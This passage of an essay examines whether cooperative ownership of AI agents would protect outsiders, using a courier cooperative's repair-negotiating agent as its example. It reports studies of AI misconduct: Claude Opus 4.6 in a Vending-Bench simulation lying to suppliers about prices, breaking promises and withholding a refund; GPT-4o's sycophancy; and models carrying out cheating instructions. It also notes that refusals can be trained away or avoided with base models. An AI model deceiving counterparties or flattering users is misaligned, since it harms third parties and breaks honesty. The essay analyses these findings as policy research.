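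NEAR tried paying people to take part. In *veNEAR Holder Rewards Program*, Gauntlet, MetaPool and colleagues (2025) proposed spending 280,682 NEAR tokens on rewards so that holders would lock 60 million. House of Stake's *HSP-003 Incentive Effectiveness & Rewards Program Close* reports that about 83% of the tokens in the programme came from 15 large deposits. Holders locked more when there was a proposal to vote on, but rewards alone made no visible difference. People may be more willing to take part when there is something to decide, and a better summary of a dull election does not give them that.

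An AI assistant that votes for members would have the same problem as Rappahannock's blank forms. Many people would never change its settings, so whoever chose the default instructions would control their votes. If the managers supplied the assistant, members' apathy could give them more power than it does now.

The outcome for the garage owner depends largely on what the couriers tell their assistants to do. If the other 59 couriers vote and are evenly split, the chance that one vote decides the outcome (p) is about 5%, so voting to keep a $60 discount is worth about $3 to each courier. A courier who values the time needed to study the proposal at $10 won't vote, except for reasons of conscience. If an assistant reduces that time to 30 cents' worth, the couriers who care only about the money will vote too. An assistant could also tell them that the competitor's quote was invented, and some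 might then vote to give up the discount because they value honesty. But an assistant told to get its owner the best deal would vote to keep it.

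## Whether cooperatives stay under their members' control

The couriers' votes can help the garage owner only while the couriers still run their cooperative, and many observers have doubted that members keep control for long. Beatrice and Sidney Webb, British social reformers who studied cooperatives, argued that worker-owned cooperatives either fail as businesses or stop being democratic. *¿Las cooperativas de trabajadores degeneran?* (Dean, 2013), a thesis on worker cooperatives in Uruguay, quotes their 1920 verdict that the few survivors had become "associations of capitalists", which made their profits by employing other people. Economists call this process degeneration.

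Members can lose control of a cooperative in three ways. They may replace members who leave with hired workers who have no vote. Managers may gain so much power that members' votes stop mattering, as the sociologist Robert Michels expected of democratic organisations in general under his "iron law of oligarchy". Or the members may sell the business to investors. These changes affect outsiders differently, and the evidence for each differs too.

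### Why members might hire people instead of admitting them

In *On the stability of the cooperative type of organization*, Ben-Ner (1984) explains why success can tempt members to stop admitting others. Suppose that 100 people own a worker cooperative and that each adds $60,000 a year to its income, so each takes home $60,000. Similar workers elsewhere earn $40,000. When a member retires, the others can admit a new member, who will also take $60,000, or hire somebody for $40,000. If the hired worker does the job equally well, the other 99 members can split the remaining $20,000, which gives them about $202 each.

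That is a small raise, but it grows as members repeat the choice.

| Members | Hired workers | Income per member |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $60,000 |
| 99 | 1 | $60,202 |
| 75 | 25 | $66,667 |
| 50 | 50 | $80,000 |
| 10 | 90 | $240,000 |
| 1 | 99 | $2,040,000 |

The members never have to dismiss anyone. They only have to stop admitting people as others retire, and eventually one owner employs 99 workers. In general, if each of M members receives D and the going wage is w, replacing one member raises the income of each of the others by

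(D − w)/(M − 1).

A cooperative has a financial reason to hire non-members whenever its members earn more than the going wage. A struggling cooperative, whose members earn less than they could elsewhere, has no such reason.

Members may work harder than employees because they share the profit and have a say in decisions. Pérotin, whose review of worker cooperatives appears below, reports that French and Italian cooperatives with a higher proportion of members were more productive. But this advantage has to be very large to remove the temptation to hire employees. A hired worker who adds only $45,000 still leaves the members $5,000 to share after the $40,000 wage. Hiring becomes unprofitable only when a hired worker adds less than $40,000, and an investor-owned firm that employed the same people would then lose money. Ben-Ner therefore expects cooperatives to last best in marginal industries,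 where investors could not make a profit but cooperation makes members productive enough to earn a living.

Members could also sell places in the cooperative. If a place is worth an extra $20,000 a year for ten years, a newcomer might pay nearly $200,000 for it, and the existing members would lose nothing by admitting that person. But few workers have $200,000, and Ben-Ner concludes that a market in memberships is not generally enough to keep a cooperative from changing.

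A simpler remedy is to give hired workers the same share of the profit as members. In the example, each hired worker would then cost $60,000, and the members would gain nothing by hiring. French law requires roughly this of worker cooperatives, which must divide the workers' part of the profit among members and non-members on the same terms (Pérotin, *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives*).

### How many workers have no vote

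In several well-known groups of cooperatives, most of the workers have not been members. Dean's thesis collects these figures from earlier research:

| Worker cooperatives | Period | Workers who were not members |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1933 | Just over 20% |
| Israel | 1988 | More than 55% |
| France | Mid-1970s | About two-thirds |
| Mondragon, Spain | 2012 | About 70% |

The Israeli figures exclude the kibbutzim, communal settlements whose members live as well as work together. By 1988, non-members made up more than 80% of the workers in Israeli manufacturing cooperatives. One cause was the price of joining, which rose as the cooperatives accumulated property. Another was equal pay. Cooperatives that paid all their members alike had trouble admitting managers, who could earn more elsewhere, or unskilled workers, who would have earned less elsewhere, so they hired both at market wages.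 The Israeli labour federation, to which the cooperatives belonged, disapproved of hired labour and repeatedly tried and failed to reverse the trend.

Among the American plywood cooperatives, the process went much further at Olympia Veneer than at others. In 1921, 125 workers founded the firm in the Pacific Northwest. They began hiring non-members within a few years to meet demand, and the company bought back the shares of members who left. By 1954 only a few members remained, and they sold the business to the United States Plywood Corporation.

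But Pencavel (2018), in *Worker Cooperatives*, found that non-members were usually a minority of the workers in these mills, and often a small one. Some were on probation before becoming members. Members could sell their shares on an open market, which should have helped. Even so, Dean cites two studies that found the ratio of hired workers to members rising, in one case between 1968 and 1986. Many of the mills eventually closed for reasons unrelated to who owned them, as logs became expensive and the industry moved to the South.

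Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, began in 1956 with 25 workers and had more than 80,000 by about 2009. It reached 70% non-members by expanding, rather than by replacing people as they retired. It extended its supermarket chain, Eroski, into other parts of Spain and set up or bought factories abroad, and most of the people it took on had no vote. By 2009 its 73 foreign plants employed more than 14,000 people. Mondragon had a rule limiting the proportion of non-members, but its leaders thought that competing in a global market justified some exceptions. Ben-Ner's arithmetic may still help explain why the exceptions lasted, since admitting thousands of supermarket staff as members would have meant sharing profits and job guarantees with them.

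Ideology seems to have restrained hiring in the kibbutzim. Simons and Ingram's *Organization and ideology* examines their use of hired labour from 1951 to 1965, when many needed more workers than they had but regarded employing people as contrary to socialism. GEO's *Degeneration and Regeneration in Worker Cooperatives* (2019), an article for people who run cooperatives, discusses the finding that kibbutzim with a stronger collective ideology hired fewer outsiders. The Israeli urban cooperatives faced similar disapproval and hired more anyway, so disapproval probably restrains hiring more when it comes from members than from a federation above them.

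### Whether success drives the hiring

The high shares of non-members don't prove that Ben-Ner was right about the cause. Cooperatives might hire non-members because they need seasonal staff, or because new workers don't want to join. If members hire non-members to divide the profit among fewer people, cooperatives should hire more of them as members' earnings rise above the going wage.

Dean (2019), in *Do successful worker-managed firms degenerate?*, tested Ben-Ner's explanation with social security records on Uruguayan worker cooperatives from 1996 to 2013. Changes in a cooperative's success had no apparent effect on how many non-members it hired, which is evidence against that explanation. It is not evidence against degeneration itself, because the share of hired workers, who have no vote, still rose over the period.

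Uruguayan law may have kept cooperatives from hiring more workers who are not members. A worker cooperative there pays no corporate tax or employer payroll tax if it has fewer than one permanent employee for every five members. Dean's earlier thesis shows that cooperatives cluster just below a 20% share of hired workers, which suggests that some hire as many people as they can without losing the tax relief. In a country without such a rule, successful cooperatives might well hire more.

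French cooperatives provide the best evidence that members can regain control they have lost. *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms* (Estrin and Jones, 1992) followed 283 of them from 1970 to 1979. The ratio of hired workers to members rose with age in younger cooperatives and fell with age in older ones. Eric Batstone had found the same pattern in a sample of 60 French cooperatives and explained it as a conflict between generations. In his account, a small group founds the cooperative and runs it by meeting together. As it grows, it takes on managers, bank loans and employees, and the founders keep their special status. Later the founders retire, while younger and hired workers press for a say, and the cooperative admits more members and starts electing representatives.

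Batstone compared young cooperatives with old ones instead of following each over its life, so the old ones may have had more members because those that stopped admitting people had already closed or been sold. Estrin and Jones followed the same firms, but only for ten years. French profit-sharing also removes much of the reason to exclude people, so the recovery might not happen where members can keep the profit to themselves.

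Other cases suggest that members can deliberately reverse the process. Some kibbutzim hired workers to open factories and later replaced them with machinery, and one study found that kibbutzim relied less on hired workers in the early 1980s than in the early 1970s. Mondragon's members voted to make cooperatives of some companies the group had bought, and the group had begun to offer membership to Eroski's staff outside the Basque Country. But this was slow, as the figure of about 70% dates from after these changes had started.

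### Survival is a different question

Cooperatives do not seem to close more often than other firms. Pérotin gives these average yearly closure rates:

| Country and period | Worker cooperatives | Conventional firms |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1976–83 (conventional firms 1980–83) | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| UK, 1976–81 (conventional firms 1974–82) | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| France, 1979–2002 | 10% | 11% |

If 6.9% of firms closed each year, about 49 of 100 would still be open after ten years, compared with 35 if 10% closed each year. The gap is much smaller in the longer French series. In Uruguay, 243 worker cooperatives were also less likely to close than about 22,000 other firms, after adjusting for other differences between them.

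These figures contradict the Webbs' view that most worker cooperatives fail as businesses, but they don't measure whether members kept control. A cooperative with ten members and 90 employees counts as a survivor. Conversely, Dean points out that in the Uruguayan data, a cooperative that turned into an ordinary company would appear to have closed.

### What happens to the people who are hired

Some people who work in worker cooperatives are hired workers, not members. *Workplace democracy and job flows* (Alves, Burdin and Dean, 2016) compared how often Uruguayan firms created and cut jobs between 1996 and 2009. Each month, conventional firms created and cut jobs equal to about 4% of their workforce. The rate in cooperatives was less than half that, but only members' jobs were more stable. Cooperatives created and cut hired workers' jobs at a higher rate than conventional firms did.

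Some of this turnover may be harmless, because cooperatives might hire outsiders mainly for short-term work. But it fits what happened at Mondragon after the 2008 financial crisis. The group cut 10,000 jobs, and Pérotin writes that it laid off non-members on a massive scale. Members took pay cuts in some cooperatives, but Mondragon guaranteed them work, moving them to another cooperative in the group if necessary. In 2013 its appliance maker, Fagor, went bankrupt. Fagor had 1,900 Basque members, 200 Basque workers on short contracts, and employees in foreign subsidiaries. GEO cites research by Sharryn Kasmir which found that these three kinds of workers fared very differently afterwards.

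When nearly every worker is a member, the same wish for security has a better result, because members share losses through lower pay. By Pencavel's estimates, a 10% fall in the price of plywood led conventional mills to cut employment by about 7%, while the cooperatives cut almost no jobs and reduced hourly pay by about 10%. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, found a similar pattern in Italy, where cooperatives paid 14% less on average than other firms but had steadier employment. When many of the staff are not members, members can protect their own jobs and most of their pay by dismissing non-members.

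Hiring workers instead of admitting them as members also affects people who never work for the cooperative. In Kwok and colleagues' model, new members make a cooperative more willing to pay for safeguards. Degeneration leaves fewer members to share the cost, so they have reason to reject some safeguards that the original members would have accepted.

### When managers take over

The statistics on hired labour provide little evidence about Michels's worry, because Pérotin and Dean both leave the quality of democracy among members out of their definitions of degeneration. A cooperative in which every worker has a vote but the manager decides everything would look healthy in their figures.

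The plywood cooperatives mostly stayed under their members' control. Members elected boards from among themselves and replaced directors often, so no small group stayed in charge. The cooperatives had one or two supervisors on each shift, compared with six or seven in conventional mills. When one cooperative became a conventional firm, the number of supervisors quadrupled. Some hired managers quit because the workers they supervised, who were also their employers, kept challenging them. But the work was fairly uniform, and most members could do several of the jobs and judge how well others did them.

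Larger or more technical businesses have to rely more on specialists. As government support shrank in the 1980s, Italian cooperatives increasingly hired supervisors with business backgrounds from outside the cooperative movement. They also encouraged members to think of membership as a financial investment. These changes probably altered what people in the cooperatives considered a good decision, though they did not necessarily take power away from members. The Italian supermarkets that Duarte and colleagues studied set prices like profit-maximising firms, even though their customers owned them.

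Members of some growing cooperatives keep control by combining elected representatives with meetings open to everyone. According to GEO, Chris Cornforth, who studied British worker cooperatives, thinks members can delegate decisions without losing control if they also train newcomers in how the cooperative works, rotate jobs and maintain shared values. These practices take time that a competitor can spend on production, and members who only subscribe to an online service have no jobs to rotate.

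Outsiders may do better or worse under a powerful manager than they would if the members voted. If the couriers pay their manager a bonus for cheap repairs, the manager has a reason to let the agent lie, even if most couriers would object. But a manager who fears a lawsuit might forbid lying when most couriers want the discount.

### Selling the cooperative

Members who sell their cooperative to investors get money now for its future value. Suppose a savings institution has £1 billion in reserves and one million members. If the members convert it into a company and divide the shares equally, each gets shares worth perhaps £1,000. Earlier members built up much of that reserve, and future members would have benefited from it, but only current members vote on the conversion.

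British building societies, which take savings and lend for mortgages, belonged to their customers until a 1986 law let them convert into companies. Abbey National converted in 1989, and Halifax, the largest, followed in 1997 along with several others. Members received free shares or cash, and some people opened accounts at several societies in the hope of a payment. Pérotin treats the conversions as a sign that the temptation to take collectively owned capital can be real. Managers could not convert a society without its members' approval, so members used their democratic control to end their own cooperatives.

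A customer-owned lender can use its surplus to charge borrowers less or pay savers more, while a company has to consider its shareholders' returns. As with credit unions, customers who own a lender have less reason than shareholders to want risky bets. Northern Rock, a building society that became a company in 1997, grew quickly with money borrowed on financial markets, and the government had to nationalise it in 2008. But Dunfermline, a building society that had never converted, failed the following year after making risky property loans. The two cases are consistent with investor ownership encouraging more risk-taking, but they also show that customer ownership did not reliably protect taxpayers.

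Such a sale doesn't always harm outsiders. In Abrardi and colleagues' model, a monopoly's higher prices can limit harmful use. The couriers' garage owner would probably notice no difference if investors bought the agent, since the new owners could sell the couriers the same discounts.

Law can prevent members from selling their cooperative for their own benefit. Italian cooperatives must put at least 20% of each year's surplus into reserves, and members who leave generally get back only what they paid in. In France and Italy, and at Mondragon, members cannot divide the collective reserves even if they close the cooperative. What remains goes to another cooperative, a cooperative institution or a charity. Supporters call this arrangement an asset lock.

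Economists long worried that members would not invest money they could never take out. According to Pérotin, the few careful studies found no such problem. One compared about 500 French cooperatives with several thousand other firms and found that the cooperatives invested at least as much in every industry it covered. An asset lock removes the members' windfall, but it can't make them admit employees as members or care about people outside. Mondragon has an asset lock, yet most of its workers were not members.

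### The cost of training an AI model

A cooperative that wanted to train its own leading AI model would need far more money than its members could pay in dues. Investors could ask for a share of control in return for that money. OpenAI has been in this position, but no cooperative has yet.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to benefit humanity. It was never a cooperative, and its users have no votes in it. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes how its structure changed as it needed more money. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, kept it under the nonprofit's full control, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive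 $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

Late in 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up full control of the company in exchange for shares, and reportedly planned to remove the caps on investors' returns. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. Researchers and former insiders protested, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, was already suing. OpenAI then revised the plan. When it completed the change in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control and the right to appoint the company's directors, but investors received ordinary shares that grow in value with the company. Weiss reads this as a sign that OpenAI removed or altered the caps, though critics noted that it had not published the details.

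Investors therefore got part of what they wanted without outvoting the nonprofit. Weiss argues that formal control is only one source of power in such companies. Whoever supplies the money or the computing power can influence the people with the votes, who may give in if they expect the company to fail otherwise. The members of a cooperative could face the same pressure even if investors had no votes.

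The loss to the public may be smaller than it looks, because Weiss doubts that the caps did much good. Technology companies often invest in AI developers to get early access to their models, and a cap on profits doesn't affect that motive. Investors with capped returns may also be less willing to give up money now for a safer product that would pay off later. Weiss adds that unusual structures can drive away the capital and staff that responsible developers need. But even if the caps were a weak safeguard, their loss shows how dependence on investors works. The nonprofit kept control only after a public fight in which the attorneys general of two states took an interest. If the members of an ordinary cooperative agreed to drop a promise, outsiders might have no official to appeal to.

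### Cooperatives that only run models

Running open-weight models takes far less capital, so the Inference Cooperative can rely on dues and does not need to offer investors a stake. But it might have to borrow if it wanted to buy its own processors. A lender might then demand a say over prices or a promise not to spend money on cleaner power, and members who wanted to keep the machines would have to accept.

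A researcher published by the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026) argues that community-owned AI can stay democratic only if changes in finance, governance and infrastructure protect it from corporate capture. The researcher also asks whether open models redistribute power when a few companies control the resources needed to build and run them. A cooperative with no investors on its board can still depend on a company for its servers.

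Ben-Ner's mechanism could also appear in a cooperative of users. Suppose that 100 members run an AI service and sell access to 900 other customers, each of whom brings in $4 of profit a month. Each member receives $36 a month. If one customer becomes a member, 101 members share the profit from 899 customers, and each receives about $35.60. Admitting that customer costs each existing member about 40 cents a month, so the members have a reason not to admit customers. At the Inference Cooperative every subscriber has a vote, which removes this incentive as long as the cooperative doesn't start selling to non-members.

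AI may make the original problem worse in worker cooperatives. In the first example, members gained $202 each by hiring somebody for $40,000. If an AI agent could do a retiring member's work for $10,000 a year, the other 99 would gain about $505 each. The French remedy of sharing profit with non-members would not remove this incentive, because no profit would be shared with an agent. A limit on hired workers would not remove it either, because the cooperative would not have hired anyone. The number of people with a vote could fall from 100 to ten while every worker was still a member.

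## Whether members' decisions change what the AI does

However many members vote, their decision affects the garage owner only if it changes what the agent writes to him. A dairy cooperative that votes to give up plastic bottles can stop buying them. But the couriers rent a model that another company trained, and that training may keep the model from following a rule they pass.

Owners can shape an AI by choosing the model, writing its standing instructions, training it further, setting rules for the people who use it, and limiting its agents' permissions. How many of these a small cooperative controls depends on how it gets the model.

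| Means of control | Closed model rented from its developer | Open-weight model on a host's servers | Open-weight model on the cooperative's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Whatever developers sell | Whatever the host offers | Any the machines can run |
| Standing instructions | Yes, within the developer's fixed rules | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | If the developer offers it | If the host offers it | Yes, if members can afford it |
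| Rules for members | Yes, on top of the developer's | Yes, on top of the host's | Yes, on top of any licence terms |
| Agents' permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Inference Cooperative belongs mostly in the middle column.

Permissions are the most dependable of these controls for a small group, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model does, while standing instructions work only if the model follows them. The couriers could have a program block any message that mentions a competitor's price unless a matching quote is on file. Such limits can fail, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in, but a repair-booking agent has much less opportunity to get around them.

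### What developers build in for outsiders

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules that nobody outside OpenAI can change come first, followed by instructions from developers (anyone who builds a service on the model) and then instructions from users. A cooperative that built an agent on an OpenAI model would be the developer, and its members would be the users.

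Several of the fixed rules protect non-members. The model should refuse to help with illicit behaviour, and it should not give out people's private information, even if it is available online. It should therefore refuse to give an abusive former partner someone's home address, however the cooperative had voted. Agents should also prefer methods that cause the least disruption to both users and non-users.

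Honesty has weaker protection. By default the model should not mislead users, developers or third parties, but a developer or user can override this with an explicit instruction, though not a vague one. OpenAI also treats deception by an agent as a high-risk activity that needs explicit authorisation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) again describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this rule in either revision.

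For the garage owner, the outcome depends on who asks for what.

| Cooperative's standing instructions | Courier's request | Conduct the Spec calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about lying | Find a cheap repair | Honest negotiation |
| Nothing about lying | Invent a lower quote | Possibly the lie |
| Never lie to garages | Invent a lower quote | Honest negotiation |
| Invent quotes when useful | Find a cheap repair | Possibly the lie |

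In two of these cases, the lie is possible but not certain, because the model might treat a false statement made for money as illicit and refuse to make it. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid scams, and the company can act against an account that breaks them.

In the first case, the garage owner benefits if the couriers never vote, because the agent should then be honest by default. In the third case, a single vote binds all sixty couriers, because the cooperative's instructions outrank any one member's. The couriers can therefore give the garage owner more protection than OpenAI does, or try to take away the protection he already has.

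OpenAI also wants each agent to work within an agreed scope, which can specify its tools, its spending limit and when it must ask for approval. The agent should stop when its time runs out, and any other agents it uses must keep to the same scope. Members could vote on all these limits. But an agent that the couriers had told to lie would not warn the garage owner, because the Spec forbids models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. OpenAI monitors its services for misuse, but it would not refer a $60 lie to the police, because it may refer only cases that involve serious threats to safety.

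Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from the people whose interests it should consider. Its example is a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. An agent built on Claude should therefore refuse to invent a quote, but it need not tell the garage owner that the couriers would have paid more.

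Businesses that build on Claude can change many of its defaults. Anthropic wants Claude to give them the benefit of the doubt when an instruction has a plausible business reason, but to give less as the potential harm increases. When clients' wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the rules that protect others. Anthropic sets absolute prohibitions, which it calls "hard constraints", only for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

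These approaches resemble Korinek and Balwit's two kinds of alignment. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want models to pursue this goal on their own because it does not want to settle moral questions for everybody. That is close to direct alignment within fixed limits. Anthropic's approach is closer to social alignment, because Claude is supposed to weigh the interests of people who give it no instructions. The garage owner then depends less on the couriers' moral judgment and more on that of Anthropic, where he also has no vote.

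### Written rules and actual behaviour

A published rule describes what a developer is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, even though the Spec discourages flattery. OpenAI attributed the problem to changes that included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

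A cooperative that trains a model on its members' ratings risks the same problem. Members would see the low repair price and approve, but the cooperative would not ask the garage owner, who might have rated the same negotiation very differently. The ratings from OpenAI's users pulled the model away from a rule meant to protect those users, and members' ratings would give even less support to a rule that protects outsiders.

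Making AI agents more loyal to their users would not solve this problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf. It gives an example of disloyalty in which a shopper wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but picks the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty.

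Member ownership addresses that problem well, because a cooperative has less reason to take a seller's money at its members' expense. But the couriers' agent is already loyal to the couriers. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the people an agent deals with, whom the law of agency also protects. For example, the law encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the other side can decide whether to do business and knows whom to hold responsible. A garage owner who knew that an agent represented sixty couriers would at least know whom to complain to.

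### Keeping or removing the protections

A cooperative that rents a closed model gets the developer's protections and cannot remove the fixed ones, although a determined member may find ways round them. With an open-weight model, the only protections it gets are the behaviours the model learned in training. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, which it describes as designed for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. If a cooperative ran one this way, no company would monitor its conversations or threaten to close its account.

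A cooperative could also train away its AI's habit of refusing. Riedl and Desai point out that malicious users can avoid refusals altogether by running a base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse. This takes suitable hardware and some skill, but a cooperative would get both more easily than a single courier because it can pool its members' money.

Most cooperatives would not want to do this. They are more likely to keep the model's existing protections without checking what they are. Many of the Inference Cooperative's models come from Chinese developers, so neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution applies to them. Members could be wrong to assume that every model treats third parties the way Claude is supposed to.

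In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest as a starting point that agents should not do anything that would be illegal for their users to do. This minimum would apply whoever owned the agent, and it would rule out an invented quote wherever the law forbids one. They recognise that the law is sometimes silent or ambiguous, and in those cases the agent's conduct would still depend on its developer and owners.

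### Fitting a model to a group

Members can train a model to share their outlook, rather than only give it instructions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested how well this works and what else it changes. They used three methods to fit four small open-weight models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, which gave 156 combinations.

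The simplest method was a one-line label naming the group the model should represent. The other two trained the model further on answers that matched the group's most common responses in national surveys. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate those answers, while direct preference optimisation used pairs of answers and trained it to favour the group's answer in each pair. The researchers then gave the models new questions on which the groups disagreed.

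| Method | Match when the model was fitted to the group | Match when the model was fitted to another group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line label | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Labeling the model as a group's representative made almost no difference, so a cooperative that only tells a model "you represent couriers" should not expect it to adopt couriers' opinions. Training had a much larger effect, but even with the best method, the model matched the group on only about two in five of these questions. The experiment did not test how well models obey specific orders such as "never invent a quote."

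The same amount of training also improved the models' match with some groups' answers more than others. The models were at first closer to men's answers than to women's, but training improved the match with women's answers about three times as much, and the models ended up closer to women's. The models already matched Democrats' answers better than Republicans', and training roughly doubled the gap. Two cooperatives that spent the same amount on training could therefore end up with different amounts of influence over their models.

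Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One test used posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other readers, and removed those that revealed the writer's group. After preference training, models fitted to Democrats generally affirmed the writers more than before, and models fitted to Republicans affirmed them less, although the training wasn't meant to cause either change.

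Supervised fine-tuning also had the side effect, in nearly every case, of making the model more willing to accept the writer's account of the conflict. Something similar could happen when a courier asks whether a garage has been treated fairly, since the garage owner is not there to give their side. But the scores measure only how a model responds to the writer, not what happens to anyone else, and Zhao and colleagues decline to call these changes in tone better or worse.

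An average can hide such changes. In nine of the 52 cases that used preference training, the combined sycophancy score barely moved although at least one of its seven components had shifted a lot. A cooperative that checked only the combined score would have missed these shifts. The study trained each version only once. Its models all had fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger models might change in other ways.

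Training on a group's most common answer also discards the minority's answers. Suppose 35 of the sixty couriers would allow invented quotes and 25 would not. The training data would contain only the majority's answer, and the minority's answer would count as a mistake. In a meeting, the 25 could argue for a compromise, such as allowing hard bargaining but no false statements. With training, the couriers most concerned about the garage owner could lose their influence even though nobody had voted against them.

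A group could instead describe itself and let the model infer what its members want. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested this with 17 models and 12,149 examples from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. In one task, a model read a profile of a community and picked the reply that its members had liked best, usually from about four. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

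These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better, but two findings may still hold. Models did worse with small communities than with popular ones, and they did better when they saw a community's actual conversations instead of a summary. Sixty couriers are a very small community, so if they want honest negotiation, it would be better to write that down than to rely on a model to infer it from what they are like.

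Both studies measure how closely a model matches a group, not how much it harms outsiders. A model could match the couriers' wishes perfectly and still cheat local garages.

### Agents that cheat for someone else

Experiments on delegation are more like the couriers' case. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. In another version, a machine reported the rolls, and people chose its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

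In the experiment, people who chose profit never had to ask for a lie. The couriers could likewise vote for a target, such as cutting repair bills by a fifth, and leave the method to the agent, even though many of them might never lie to a garage owner in person. Voting could make this even easier, because each courier would be only one of sixty who chose the target. However, the experiment tested individuals, not groups.

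Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for an AI model. The models were far more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat outright. Forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. A cooperative that wants honesty should therefore explicitly ban invented quotes and still check the agent's messages.

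A simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, produced almost exactly the lie told to the garage owner. The company's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better deals, promised suppliers exclusive business while buying elsewhere, and told a customer that a refund was coming but never sent it.

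Anthropic had published its constitution, which includes an example of honesty in negotiations, only weeks earlier. The simulation is good evidence that such a document may not be enough to keep a model honest when its instructions strongly emphasize profit. It is weaker evidence about real negotiations, because the suppliers were simulated and the model may have treated the exercise as a game. Newer models may also behave differently.

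Any kind of owner could have told the model to do whatever it took, so ownership would matter here only if members chose different instructions than investors' managers would.

### An experiment that would test ownership more directly

None of these studies varies who writes the rules. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning couriers and garage owners to groups of ten, half of them made up only of couriers and half with five couriers and five garage owners. Each group would write rules for the agent. The same model would then negotiate repairs under each set of rules, for real money, with garage owners who had not helped write any of them.

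Researchers would count the false statements per 100 negotiations and the money that garages lost because of them. They should also record how much the couriers saved through honest bargaining, since an agent that never bargained would do no harm but would be no use to the couriers. Other groups could write rules as managers whose pay depended on a company's profit. Without that comparison, the experiment would show whether including garage owners helps, but not whether member ownership does.

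It would have to be fairly large. Suppose the agent lies in 8 of every 100 negotiations under the couriers' rules and in 4 under the joint rules. If every negotiation were independent, researchers would need about 550 under each kind of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But negotiations under the same set of rules will tend to resemble one another. If each set governs m negotiations and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

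1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 negotiations per set and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The experiment would then need about 1,600 negotiations from 80 groups under each kind of rules, and 1,600 people in total.

Reading the groups' written rules would help explain the result. If the joint groups banned invented quotes more often but the agent lied just as much, the problem would be that the model didn't follow the rules. If both kinds of group wrote the same rules, including garage owners would not have changed what the groups wanted. Repeating the negotiations with a model that lacked its developer's protections would show how much of the honesty came from those protections rather than the rules.

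The experiment would probably understate the losses in ordinary business. Garage owners who agreed to take part would know an agent might be trying to mislead them, and some would ask to see the competitor's quote.

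## Which rules and ownership designs would protect non-members

Letting garage owners help write the agent's rules is one of several ways to protect them. These remedies can be compared by how they make decision-makers count outsiders' losses. If an action gives members a benefit B and outsiders a loss H, members approve it when B is greater than w × H, where w is how much they care about outsiders' losses. Some remedies give the people who bear H a say in the decision. Others bind the decision-makers to a purpose or charge them for H, and these could work even if w were zero.

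### A say for everyone affected

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, but some of its implications troubled him. He recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

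As Fung and Gray recount, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Whom a decision affects depends on what people decide. If the couriers vote to allow invented quotes, they affect every garage in town, but far fewer people if they vote for honesty. Since nobody can work out who is affected before the vote, it has to include everyone whom any of the options would affect.

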